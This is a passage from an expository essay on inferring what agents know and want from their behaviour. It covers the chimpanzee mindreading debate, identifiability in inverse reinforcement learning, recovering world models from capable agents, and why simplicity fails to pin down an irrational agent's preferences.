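Fitzpatrick describes several controls. The subordinates might have waited to see which piece the dominant wanted, so in some trials the experimenters kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. They might also have liked eating near barriers, but they showed no preference when the barrier was transparent. In a 2001 follow-up, subordinates went for hidden food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenter put it there, or if a dominant that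 had watched was swapped for one that had not.

Povinelli and Vonk replied in 2006 that such experiments can't provide evidence of mindreading. A subordinate can't observe the dominant's experience, so she has to work out what he sees from things like a barrier between his eyes and the food. But she could also predict his behaviour directly from the barrier, using the rule "dominants rarely go for food when a barrier is in the way". A behaviour-reader with this rule would make the same choices as a mindreader.

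Tomasello and Call answered that this rule doesn't explain the other experiments. In a 2006 study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, for example, chimpanzees could steal food from a person in a booth by reaching through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. The person could see both pieces of food, but the chimpanzees preferred the tunnel that hid their reach. Behaviour-readers would need another rule for this, while an understanding of seeing would explain both results. Povinelli and Vonk replied that mindreaders must notice all the same cues and then infer mental states, so mindreading can't be simpler.

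The two sides were measuring different things. Fitzpatrick lists five kinds of simplicity that bear on the subordinate's choice:

| The simplest explanation is the one that… | Attribution it favours |
|---|---|
| uses one general concept for many situations | Mindreading |
| gives the animal fewer things to represent | Behaviour-reading |
| uses the least sophisticated process | Behaviour-reading |
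| explains similar behaviour in humans and apes in a similar way | Mindreading |
| needs the fewest evolutionary changes | Mindreading |

Counting the rows would be pointless, because Fitzpatrick says the list could go on indefinitely. An observer would need a reason to favor one kind of simplicity over another.

### When simplicity counts as evidence

Sober thinks simplicity is sometimes a reason to favor one attribution over another, but why it is a reason varies from case to case. In one case the reason is logical. "She keeps track of barriers" can't be less probable than "she keeps track of barriers and thinks about seeing", because the longer claim includes the shorter one. Sober's "razor of silence" is the rule that if there is evidence only for the shorter claim, we should have no opinion about whether she thinks about seeing.

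Under the "razor of denial", we would go further and conclude that the chimpanzee does not think about seeing. Sober rejects this step. "She keeps track of barriers and does not think about seeing" is also longer than "she keeps track of barriers", so logic does not favour it over the mindreading claim. Povinelli and Vonk's argument can therefore support withholding judgement, but not the conclusion that chimpanzees are only behaviour-readers.

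In another kind of case, the simpler explanation makes the observations more probable. Sober shows that one common cause can make them more probable than several separate causes would under some assumptions, but less probable under others. So he looks for an experiment in which mindreading and behaviour-reading predict different patterns.

*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) describes his proposal to combine the tunnel task with another of Melis's tasks, in which chimpanzees preferred to steal through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. A chimpanzee with separate rules for tunnels and trapdoors may follow one and not the other. If 80 out of 100 chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel and 80 choose the quiet trapdoor, about 64 should choose both if the rules are separate. More than 64 should choose both if the two choices depend on the same thought about what the person will notice.

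Andrews objects that a chimpanzee who only reads behaviour could also connect the two tasks. She might group opaque tunnels and quiet trapdoors together as situations in which competitors don't detect her, using "detect" in the sense that litmus paper detects acid. Some chimpanzees might also make both safe choices just because they are unusually cautious. A correlation would therefore show that the choices have something in common, but not that the common factor is a thought about the person's mind. Clatterbuck, too, argues that Sober's approach doesn't answer Povinelli and Vonk.

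However, their objection may be too broad. Halina argues in *Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that it applies to all theoretical claims. Physicists also infer unobservable things from observations and use them to predict other observations, and a sceptic could always propose a rule that links the two sets of observations directly. If the sceptic may write a new rule after every experiment, the behaviour-reading account will always match the mindreading account's predictions, but only because it no longer predicts anything in advance.

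### What another agent falsely believes

People understand what others can see, and also that others can be wrong. For many years, apes failed tests of this second ability that required them to choose between containers of food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching videos, a method that others had developed for infants.

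In one video, a man watches an ape-like character called King Kong hide in one of two haystacks. In another, King Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes. King Kong or the stone then moves to the other hiding place, either while the man is watching or after he has left. King Kong leaves the scene before the man returns, taking the stone with him in the second video. The man comes back and approaches the middle, giving no hint of which side he will choose. The apes watching the videos know that both hiding places are empty, so if they look at the place where the man last saw King Kong or the stone, they presumably expect him to search there.

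| Video | Apes tested | Apes that looked at either place | Looked first at the place he should search | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.098 |
| Boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 | 0.016 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the apes were equally likely to look at either place. The haystack result alone has a *p*-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the combined result was much stronger (*p* = 0.001).

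The design excluded some simple rules, such as looking at the last place where the object had been. But Krupenye and colleagues concede that apes could pass by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, though they think this rule can't easily explain all the evidence about apes. In *Apes submentalise* (2017), Heyes proposed that general processes such as memory produce the looks without any thoughts about minds. Krupenye's team then showed apes a version with inanimate objects, and the apes showed no significant preference for the "correct" box. However, they also looked ahead much less often overall, which makes the missing preference less informative.

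### Using one's own experience

In 1998, Heyes had already proposed an experiment to break the tie. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. She would then meet people wearing them. If she had never watched anyone else wear such goggles, she could not have learned how wearers behave, so she would have to use her own experience to work out who can see. Whiten calls this experience projection. He pointed out that failing the test would not rule out other kinds of mindreading.

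Chimpanzees failed versions of this test that involved begging or following someone's gaze. They did better when competing for food, where they correctly tried to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind an identical-looking one that they had previously seen through.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined the idea with their false-belief videos. They showed 23 apes an opaque cloth barrier and 24 apes one that was see-through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man goes behind such a barrier while King Kong moves an object from one box to another and then takes the object away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the man to search the first box.

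The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups (*p* = 0.46), although the 2016 result came from first looks. Kano and colleagues also compared how long each ape looked at the two boxes. Apes in the opaque group looked longer at the first box (*p* = 0.019), while those in the see-through group had no clear preference. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.033).

The behaviour rule from 2016 can't easily explain this difference, since both groups saw the same actions. But the evidence is limited. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the crucial six seconds. The team also left out trials with an earlier, black barrier, which had frightened one chimpanzee and was harder to see through. The *p*-value was 0.033, so decisions like these could affect whether the result is statistically significant.

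A behaviour-reader could also have passed the test. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that the apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks the line between an eye and an object, and then applied a rule they already had about blocked lines. Similarly, Andrews points out that a chimpanzee who puts on the opaque pair of goggles may learn that wearers can't do things, without realising that they can't see.

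Even if apes pass the test by mindreading, they may not be attributing beliefs. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have described a minimal system that only records where an agent last encountered an object. That system would be enough to pass the test with these videos, but it couldn't represent a mistake about what an object is, such as taking one toy with a red side and a blue side for two toys. Kano and colleagues propose testing apes on mistakes of that kind.

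### Replications

The 2019 experiment partly replicated the earlier one. The opaque group still looked longer at the first box (*p* = 0.032) when the analysis left out the three apes that had already seen the same version of the test. But most of the apes had taken part in 2016, and largely the same team ran both studies. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) adds support from a different method, in which apes had to help a person instead of watching a video.

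The looking test has a poor record with human infants. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the study on which the ape test was based, with two of the original researchers taking part. The team tested 160 two-year-olds with the original materials and found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all. According to *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024), there is substantial evidence that such tests work with adults, but many infant studies have failed to replicate the original result.

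The ape results could still be right despite these failures, since the ape videos were more dramatic and may have held attention better. But the failures mean nobody can defend the ape test by saying it works reliably in infants. Dogs failed a comparable barrier test, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) indicates.

### Doing without the canon

In *Doing away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), Fitzpatrick argues that we should drop the canon because an observer needs evidence to prefer either attribution and should not favor the lower one by default. He argues similarly about simplicity in his chapter on primates. He sees no general reason to think that simple theories are more often true, so a convincing appeal to simplicity must rest on something else we know about the case.

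He thinks Tomasello and Call's argument depends on what we know about the chimpanzees' past. Hare and colleagues say that their animals had few chances to learn how others behave around transparent barriers. A behaviour-reader would have had no basis for expecting the dominant to go for food behind one, whereas a mindreader could look through the barrier herself and work out that the dominant could too. If this is right, the subordinates' choices are evidence of mindreading, however many rules or concepts each explanation uses. Saying that the behaviour-reader's rule is innate doesn't help that explanation much unless the chimpanzees' ancestors often met transparent barriers.

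Fitzpatrick admits that it is hard to know what captive chimpanzees have experienced, so he suggests testing how they learn. Experimenters could change the colour or frame of a transparent barrier and see whether the animals make mistakes that a mindreader would avoid. Melis's team rewarded chimpanzees for responding to an arbitrary cue that predicted the competitor's behaviour but had nothing to do with the competitor's mind. The chimpanzees didn't learn to use the cue. Anyone who attributes their other successes to learned rules has to explain why they learned those rules so easily but not this one.

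A defender of the canon could reply that people readily see human thoughts in animals, and that demanding extra evidence for higher faculties might correct for this bias. The reply has some force, but it depends on which way observers are biased, and by how much. De Waal worries about the opposite bias, a reluctance to see human traits in other animals, which he calls "anthropodenial". If that mistake is more common, the same reasoning would support a canon that favours the higher faculty.

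## Selecting one reward function from observed behaviour

The dispute over chimpanzees is about what the animals know, since nobody doubts that they want the food. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume instead that an agent knows how its surroundings work, and try to infer what it wants.

The observer starts with the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. From these, the observer tries to find the agent's reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions to represent what the agent wants. In the standard set-up, the agent has correct beliefs about the dynamics and maximises its long-run reward.

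Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers like inferring a reward function from behaviour partly because people find it hard to write down what they want. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would otherwise have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

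Any reward function that fits a driver's observed behaviour is enough to copy that driver on the same roads. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we may need to know a person's specific rewards to predict what they will do when the environment changes.

### Rewards that fit one policy

Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three rooms. At each step it tries to go left or right, and it stays where it is if there is no door on that side. We see that it always tries to go right, so it stays in the right-hand room once it gets there. A reward that comes one step later is worth half as much to the mouse, so its discount factor, γ, is 0.5.

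Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for a list of rewards *R* exactly when, for every action *a*:

(*P*₀ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₀)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *P*₀ is the table of probabilities for the next state under the policy, *P*ₐ is the same table for action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*₀)⁻¹*R* lists how much each state is worth to an agent that follows the policy from there. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the next state under the policy is worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action.

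The rewards for the left, middle and right rooms are *l*, *m* and *r*. Being in the right room is worth *r* + *r*/2 + *r*/4 + …, which is 2*r*. The middle room is worth *m* + *r*, and the left room is worth *l* + (*m* + *r*)/2. The mouse's policy is optimal if *r* is at least *m* and the average of *m* and *r* is at least *l*.

Rewards of (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.4, 0, 1) all satisfy this. Rewards of zero in every room do too, because a mouse that doesn't care where it is has no reason to do anything else. Zero reward also satisfies the general condition for any policy, since it makes the left side 0.

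### A large margin and small rewards

Ng and Russell suggested two tie-breakers, which they called "natural heuristics". The first is to choose rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a large margin. The second is to subtract a penalty for large rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. The observer also limits the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten would otherwise make the margin ten times larger.

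For the mouse, the margin is (*m* + *r*)/2 − *l* in the left room, 1.5*r* − 0.5*m* − *l* in the middle one and *r* − *m* in the right one. These add up to 3*r* − *m* − 2*l*. If λ is the size of the penalty, the observer maximises:

3*r* − *m* − 2*l* − λ(|*l*| + |*m*| + |*r*|).

With rewards between −1 and 1, the winner depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
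| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects a single reward function unless λ is exactly 1, 2 or 3. But the observer can't determine which λ to use from the mouse's behaviour, and if the penalty is large enough, the rule again selects a reward function under which the mouse wants nothing.

The choice matters if someone shuts the door to the right-hand room while the mouse is in the middle one. With λ between 1 and 2, we would predict that the mouse stays in the middle. With any other value, we could not predict its move, because the left and middle rooms have equal rewards. A mouse whose real rewards are (0.4, 0, 1) would go left, which we would not predict from any row of the table.

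The argument for a large margin is that it gives the strongest explanation of the behaviour. But a large margin is weak evidence about an agent's actual rewards, because the agent can choose something it only slightly prefers. Amin and Singh (2016) concede in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any such rule is "heuristic".

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that, depending on the tie-breaking rule, a solver may return a reward function that doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. It still uses a rule of this kind, selecting the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known, or assumed, to be much worse than theirs. This rule adds at least some information, since the observer has to know an example of bad behaviour.

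### Maximum entropy

Real behaviour is often inconsistent. If a driver sometimes takes an odd route, there may be no sensible reward function under which all her routes are best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore assigns each route a probability instead of identifying a single best route.

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of sharp left turns. The model must match the drivers' average for each feature, but many ways of assigning probabilities to routes do that. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow. This resembles attributing the most general belief, except that the rule assumes as little as possible about what the agent will do rather than about what it believes.

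In a road network where each turn always leads to the same place, the probability of a route is then proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total reward. Routes with equal total reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it implies that drivers choose every route with equal probability.

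Ziebart and colleagues contrast maximum entropy with an earlier method that assigns probabilities at each junction. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two share their first stretch of road, the earlier method gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%. The probabilities can change for the trip from B to A because the routes branch in different places. Under maximum entropy, each route gets one third in both directions.

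They fitted the model to a fifth of the trips in GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested it on the other 7,403. The most likely route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a method based on margins and 72.4% for always choosing the fastest route. This is good evidence that the rule improves prediction, although the best version of the junction method came close, at 77.7%.

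The rule selects a unique set of probabilities for the routes, but not always a unique reward function. For example, every mile in the taxi data has both a road type and a speed category. If we add a cent per mile to the cost of every road type and subtract a cent per mile from the cost of every speed category, no route's total cost changes.

### Potential shaping

Some rewards that look very different also lead to the same behaviour. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to alter a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. The observer picks any function Φ of the states, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

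*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose Φ is 2 for the mouse's middle room and 0 for the others. The mouse gets a bonus of 1 whenever it enters the middle room and loses 2 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting halves it to 1, which cancels the bonus. In general, shaping changes the total reward of every plan from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ of that state, so the plans keep their order and maximum entropy gives them the same probabilities as before.

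We could therefore say that the mouse is indifferent to the middle room, or that it loves entering the room and hates leaving it. Both attributions lead to the same predictions as long as the mouse's discount factor stays the same.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how many reward functions fit one policy. They consider agents that get a bonus for acting unpredictably, so they take every action at least occasionally. If τ is the size of this bonus and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, the rewards that fit are:

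*f*(*s*, *a*) = τ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (the average of *v* over the next states).

The observer can choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state, and each choice gives exactly one reward function. With three rooms and two actions, there are six rewards to find, but we observe only how often the mouse goes right in each room, which gives three independent facts. That leaves three numbers free, one *v*(*s*) for each room.

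If we choose *v* = 0 everywhere, the reward is τ log π(*a*|*s*). On this attribution, the mouse likes going right for its own sake and doesn't care where it ends up. Suppose an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions and the mouse learns this. A mouse that likes the action will keep doing it and end up in the left-hand room, while one that likes the right-hand room will switch actions. The observer can therefore distinguish the two rewards after such a change, but not while the dynamics stay the same.

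*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It proves that, with fixed dynamics, an observer can identify rewards only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no estimation method can avoid this limit, and credits the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with an early version of the result from 2002.

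### Conventions that select one reward function

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward function fits the observed behaviour. One such assumption is that a particular action, called the anchor action, has a known reward in every state.

Suppose the mouse can also rest, and we assume that resting is worth 0 in every room. Putting this into Cao and colleagues' formula gives one equation for each room:

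*v*(*s*) = γ × (the average of *v* after resting) − τ log π(rest|*s*).

There are as many equations as unknowns, and because γ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution. That solution determines all the other rewards.

This works like Savage's convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and it can go wrong in the same way. Resting keeps the mouse where it is, so by this equation *v* is lowest in the room where the mouse rests most. If the mouse rests most in the right-hand room because that room is warm, the observer will conclude that it is the least valuable room.

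*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the anchor-action approach to a wider class of assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that, to identify the rewards exactly, the observer only needs to know some policy whose average reward is zero in every state. Such a policy could be always resting or wandering at random.

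Other recent papers choose one member of the set of fitting rewards without changing the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative and proves how accurately it can be estimated from limited data. This is useful if two laboratories want to get the same answer from similar data. But the proof gives no reason to think that the agent has the selected rewards rather than others in the set.

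### What more observation settles

Amin and Singh distinguish ties that experiments can break from "representational" ties, which no experiment can break. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every environment because they differ only in their units and zero point. They also put zero reward in this category, since it fits every result of every experiment. But an agent that wants nothing differs from one with preferences by more than units and zero point. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by requiring a method to succeed only for agents that do want something.

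"Experimental" ties disappear when the observer changes the environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and some of those paths go through another square, *y*. The agent may also like *y*, but we can't tell from this maze. After moving the walls, the observer finds that the agent goes to *y* instead if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

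If the experimenter can build any dynamics, Amin and Singh's method finds every reward to any desired accuracy. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. Then, for each other state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Decision theorists measure utility the same way. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because one experiment can test many states at once.

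They also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze and Ng and Russell's tie-breakers, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty.

In Amin and Singh's model, rewards depend only on the state. If rewards can also depend on the move from one state to the next, shaping leaves ties that no change in the dynamics will break, because the bonuses and losses always cancel. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, as in Cao and colleagues' model, new dynamics can break these ties. Suppose the mouse gets its bonus for going right from the left-hand room, rather than for arriving in the middle one. If we shut the door between the two rooms, the mouse should keep pushing at the door to collect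 the bonus, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover such rewards, except for an added constant, by watching agents with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar for the observer to identify the rewards if shaping one candidate in the first environment and another in the second can make the two candidates look the same.

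An observer can also tell the reward functions apart by watching two agents with different discount factors. The mouse's bonus of 1 for entering the middle room cancels a loss of 2 one step later only because γ is 0.5. For a more patient mouse with a γ of 0.9, the later loss is worth 1.8 on entry, so visiting the room brings a net loss of 0.8. That mouse might then avoid the room, whereas an equally patient mouse that is indifferent to the room would not. However, the observer must know that both agents want the same things and how patient each one is.

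An observer who only wants predictions may not need a unique reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, if the observed environments differ enough in their dynamics, the inferred rewards will work in new environments even if the reward function is not fully identified.

All these results assume that the agent knows the dynamics of each environment. A mouse in a newly rebuilt maze does not know them. If it pushes at a shut door, it may enjoy pushing or may think the door will open.

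### Inferring mistaken beliefs about the dynamics

If a driver skids on an icy road, an observer who assumes she knew how the car would behave may conclude that she wanted to skid. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) suppose instead that people often act sensibly given wrong beliefs about what their actions do. For example, many people underestimate inertia. Other researchers attribute errors to particular biases. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no one can distinguish an agent's errors from its desires by its behaviour alone.

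Reddy and colleagues begin with tasks where they know what the person wants, such as reaching a given target. They look for the internal model of the dynamics that makes the person's actions most probable. They can then use this model to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In principle, they could infer the desires and the model together, but they found that this usually made the correct model too hard to learn.

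Even when we know a person's desires, several internal models tend to fit her behaviour equally well. If we have only seen a player steer towards one target, we could suppose she believes that every button takes her straight there. That would explain any button she presses, just as supposing that the mouse wants nothing would explain anything it does. Reddy and colleagues rule out the supposition about the player by observing her with several targets, since one button can't take her straight to all of them.

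They also break ties in favour of beliefs close to the truth, which is a limited form of the principle of charity. Under this rule, the player may be wrong about what a button does, but the result she expects must be one that some button could produce. She can mix up the left and right thrusters, for example, but she can't believe that a button will teleport her.

In simulations, where the researchers knew the internal model in advance, both remedies made the inferred model more accurate. This tests whether the rules recover the true model, at least for simulated players whose errors are of the kind the method assumes. Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred model explained their actions better than the real dynamics did, and a computer used it to work out where they were trying to go and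 help them land. The result supports the method as a way to predict and assist people, but there was no independent record of the players' beliefs to check the inferred model against.

### Recovering a world model from success

An observer can sometimes infer much more about an agent that is good at many tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of such an agent contains an approximate model of its environment's dynamics. Their agent acts on a given goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences.

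A simplified example shows how the observer extracts the model. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with some fixed probability. The observer gives it the goal of pushing the door 100 times and getting it open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Before it starts, the robot must press a blue button if it is aiming for the lower range or a red one if it is aiming for the higher. A capable robot will press red if the door usually opens 40 times in 100. The observer raises the threshold from 30 until the robot switches to blue, and the switching point gives an estimate of the probability.

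Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the observer's estimate is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here δ is defined so that the agent achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), goals of up to 51 steps and a *P* of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to about 0.14. The error can be larger relative to *P* when the event is rare. For a perfect agent with the same goals and a *P* of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

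The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and dynamics that never change. The agent need not be rational in Savage's sense, but it must be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it achieves them perfectly.

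Few real agents are reliable at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Because general agents are better at some tasks than at others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) looks for guarantees about one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition.

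The procedure recovers the real dynamics, and an agent with false beliefs might not succeed often enough for the theorem to apply. To recover beliefs that may be false, Richens and colleagues instead assume only that the agent chooses actions that would work well if its own model were correct. The same procedure then returns that model, with the same limit on the error. This requires less of the agent than Savage's theorem, because the observer needs only the agent's choices, not a complete ranking of actions, and the agent can make some mistakes.

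However, the observer has to assume that the agent has such a model, and the agent must adopt the goals it receives. The method avoids the usual tie between belief and desire by assigning the agent's goals, so if the agent actually prefers red buttons, the observer will get the probabilities wrong. Richens and colleagues add that their result shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

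### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who knows what an agent wants and that its beliefs fit its present surroundings may still be unable to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to its own model of causes and effects. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision match what happens in the environment where it learned.

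In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It knows how often patients recover with each, and how often they have healthy blood pressure. We now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that always makes blood pressure healthy. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell them apart. The table shows who recovers, according to two causal models that the AI might have:

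| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure without the drug? | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug, model 1 | Recovers with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |

Both models fit everything that happens without the drug. With the drug, model 1 predicts that B cures four types and A cures one, so the AI would choose B. Model 2 predicts that A cures four and B cures two, so the AI would choose A.

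The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. B cures both of these types and A cures one. The data don't show what the drug would do for the other 60%, so the AI may believe that B would cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. B's advantage over A could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible success rate is below the lowest possible rate of some alternative. The observer is more likely to be able to do this if the new conditions were already common where the AI learned. Suppose that 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure anyway, and that B cured all of them and A cured half. B would then cure at least 90% of patients on the drug and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B.

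Weaker assumptions make the range wider. If the AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, B's advantage in the original example could be anywhere from −55 to +88 points. If we tell the AI only that something about its patients has changed, we can't rule out any decision.

An observer can learn almost nothing about some of an AI's beliefs, however much of its behaviour they see in the original environment. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour never settles whether the AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour does partly narrow down how much harm the AI thinks its decisions cause compared with an alternative.

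These results are compatible with the theorem that capable agents contain world models. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the probability of each outcome in the environment where the agent succeeds. Several causal explanations usually fit the same probabilities, and they can predict different outcomes when someone intervenes, as the doctor does by prescribing the second drug. Bellot and colleagues' limits would be tighter if the AI had also learned from some patients who took the drug.

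## Why the shortest description does not pick out the true preferences

To infer what an agent wants, an observer has to assume something about how well it pursues its goals. Ng and Russell assume that it always takes the best action, while Ziebart and colleagues allow for random errors. But people's errors are often systematic. An observer could instead infer a person's desires and her way of pursuing them together, though many combinations would fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't pick out her true desires, even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

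### Measuring simplicity

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given programming language. A million 7s in a row have a short description, because a one-line program can print them. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of rolls.

The observer can use description length as a tie-breaking rule by halving an attribution's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. An attribution whose description is 10 bits shorter than another's starts out about 1,000 times as probable.

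These lengths depend on the language. For any two languages, there is a limit to how much an object's description lengths can differ, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. But the translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the correct attribution is written "0" and every other attribution is extremely long. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem. Lewis's appeal to natural properties was one attempt to choose the language by an outside standard.

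### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, so watching her further would add nothing. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p*(*R*) is her policy.

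Their Theorem 1 states that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is that for any policy, we can define a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Without assumptions about the planner, a person's policy is little evidence of what she wants. Suppose she faces two situations with two possible actions in each, and each action has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Then there are 81 reward functions and 4 policies. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of all possible planners produce the policy we observed. So if we started out thinking that all planners were equally likely whatever she wanted, learning her policy would not change the probability of any reward function.

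An observer can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards by watching the agent in new environments. That doesn't help here, because the policy already covers every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that we can't infer how things ought to be from how they are without an extra assumption.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a household robot wants to serve this person but doesn't know her reward function. The robot's regret is the total reward that the best policy would have earned for her, minus the total that the robot's policy earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy π the robot follows:

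max over *R* of regret(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of regret(π′, *R*).

So whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

Let *D* be the worst possible regret, and let *R* be a reward function for which some policy has that regret. *D* is the gap between the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under *R*. If the robot's policy earns *x* under *R*, its regret is the highest total minus *x*. Under the opposite reward function, −*R*, its regret is *x* minus the lowest total. These two regrets add up to *D*, so at least one of them is *D*/2 or more.

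For example, if the robot chooses once between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, its regret could be as high as 2. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case.

A 2018 conference reviewer of an earlier draft of the paper objected that this part added little to what Everitt's team had proved. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

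### Three short but useless explanations

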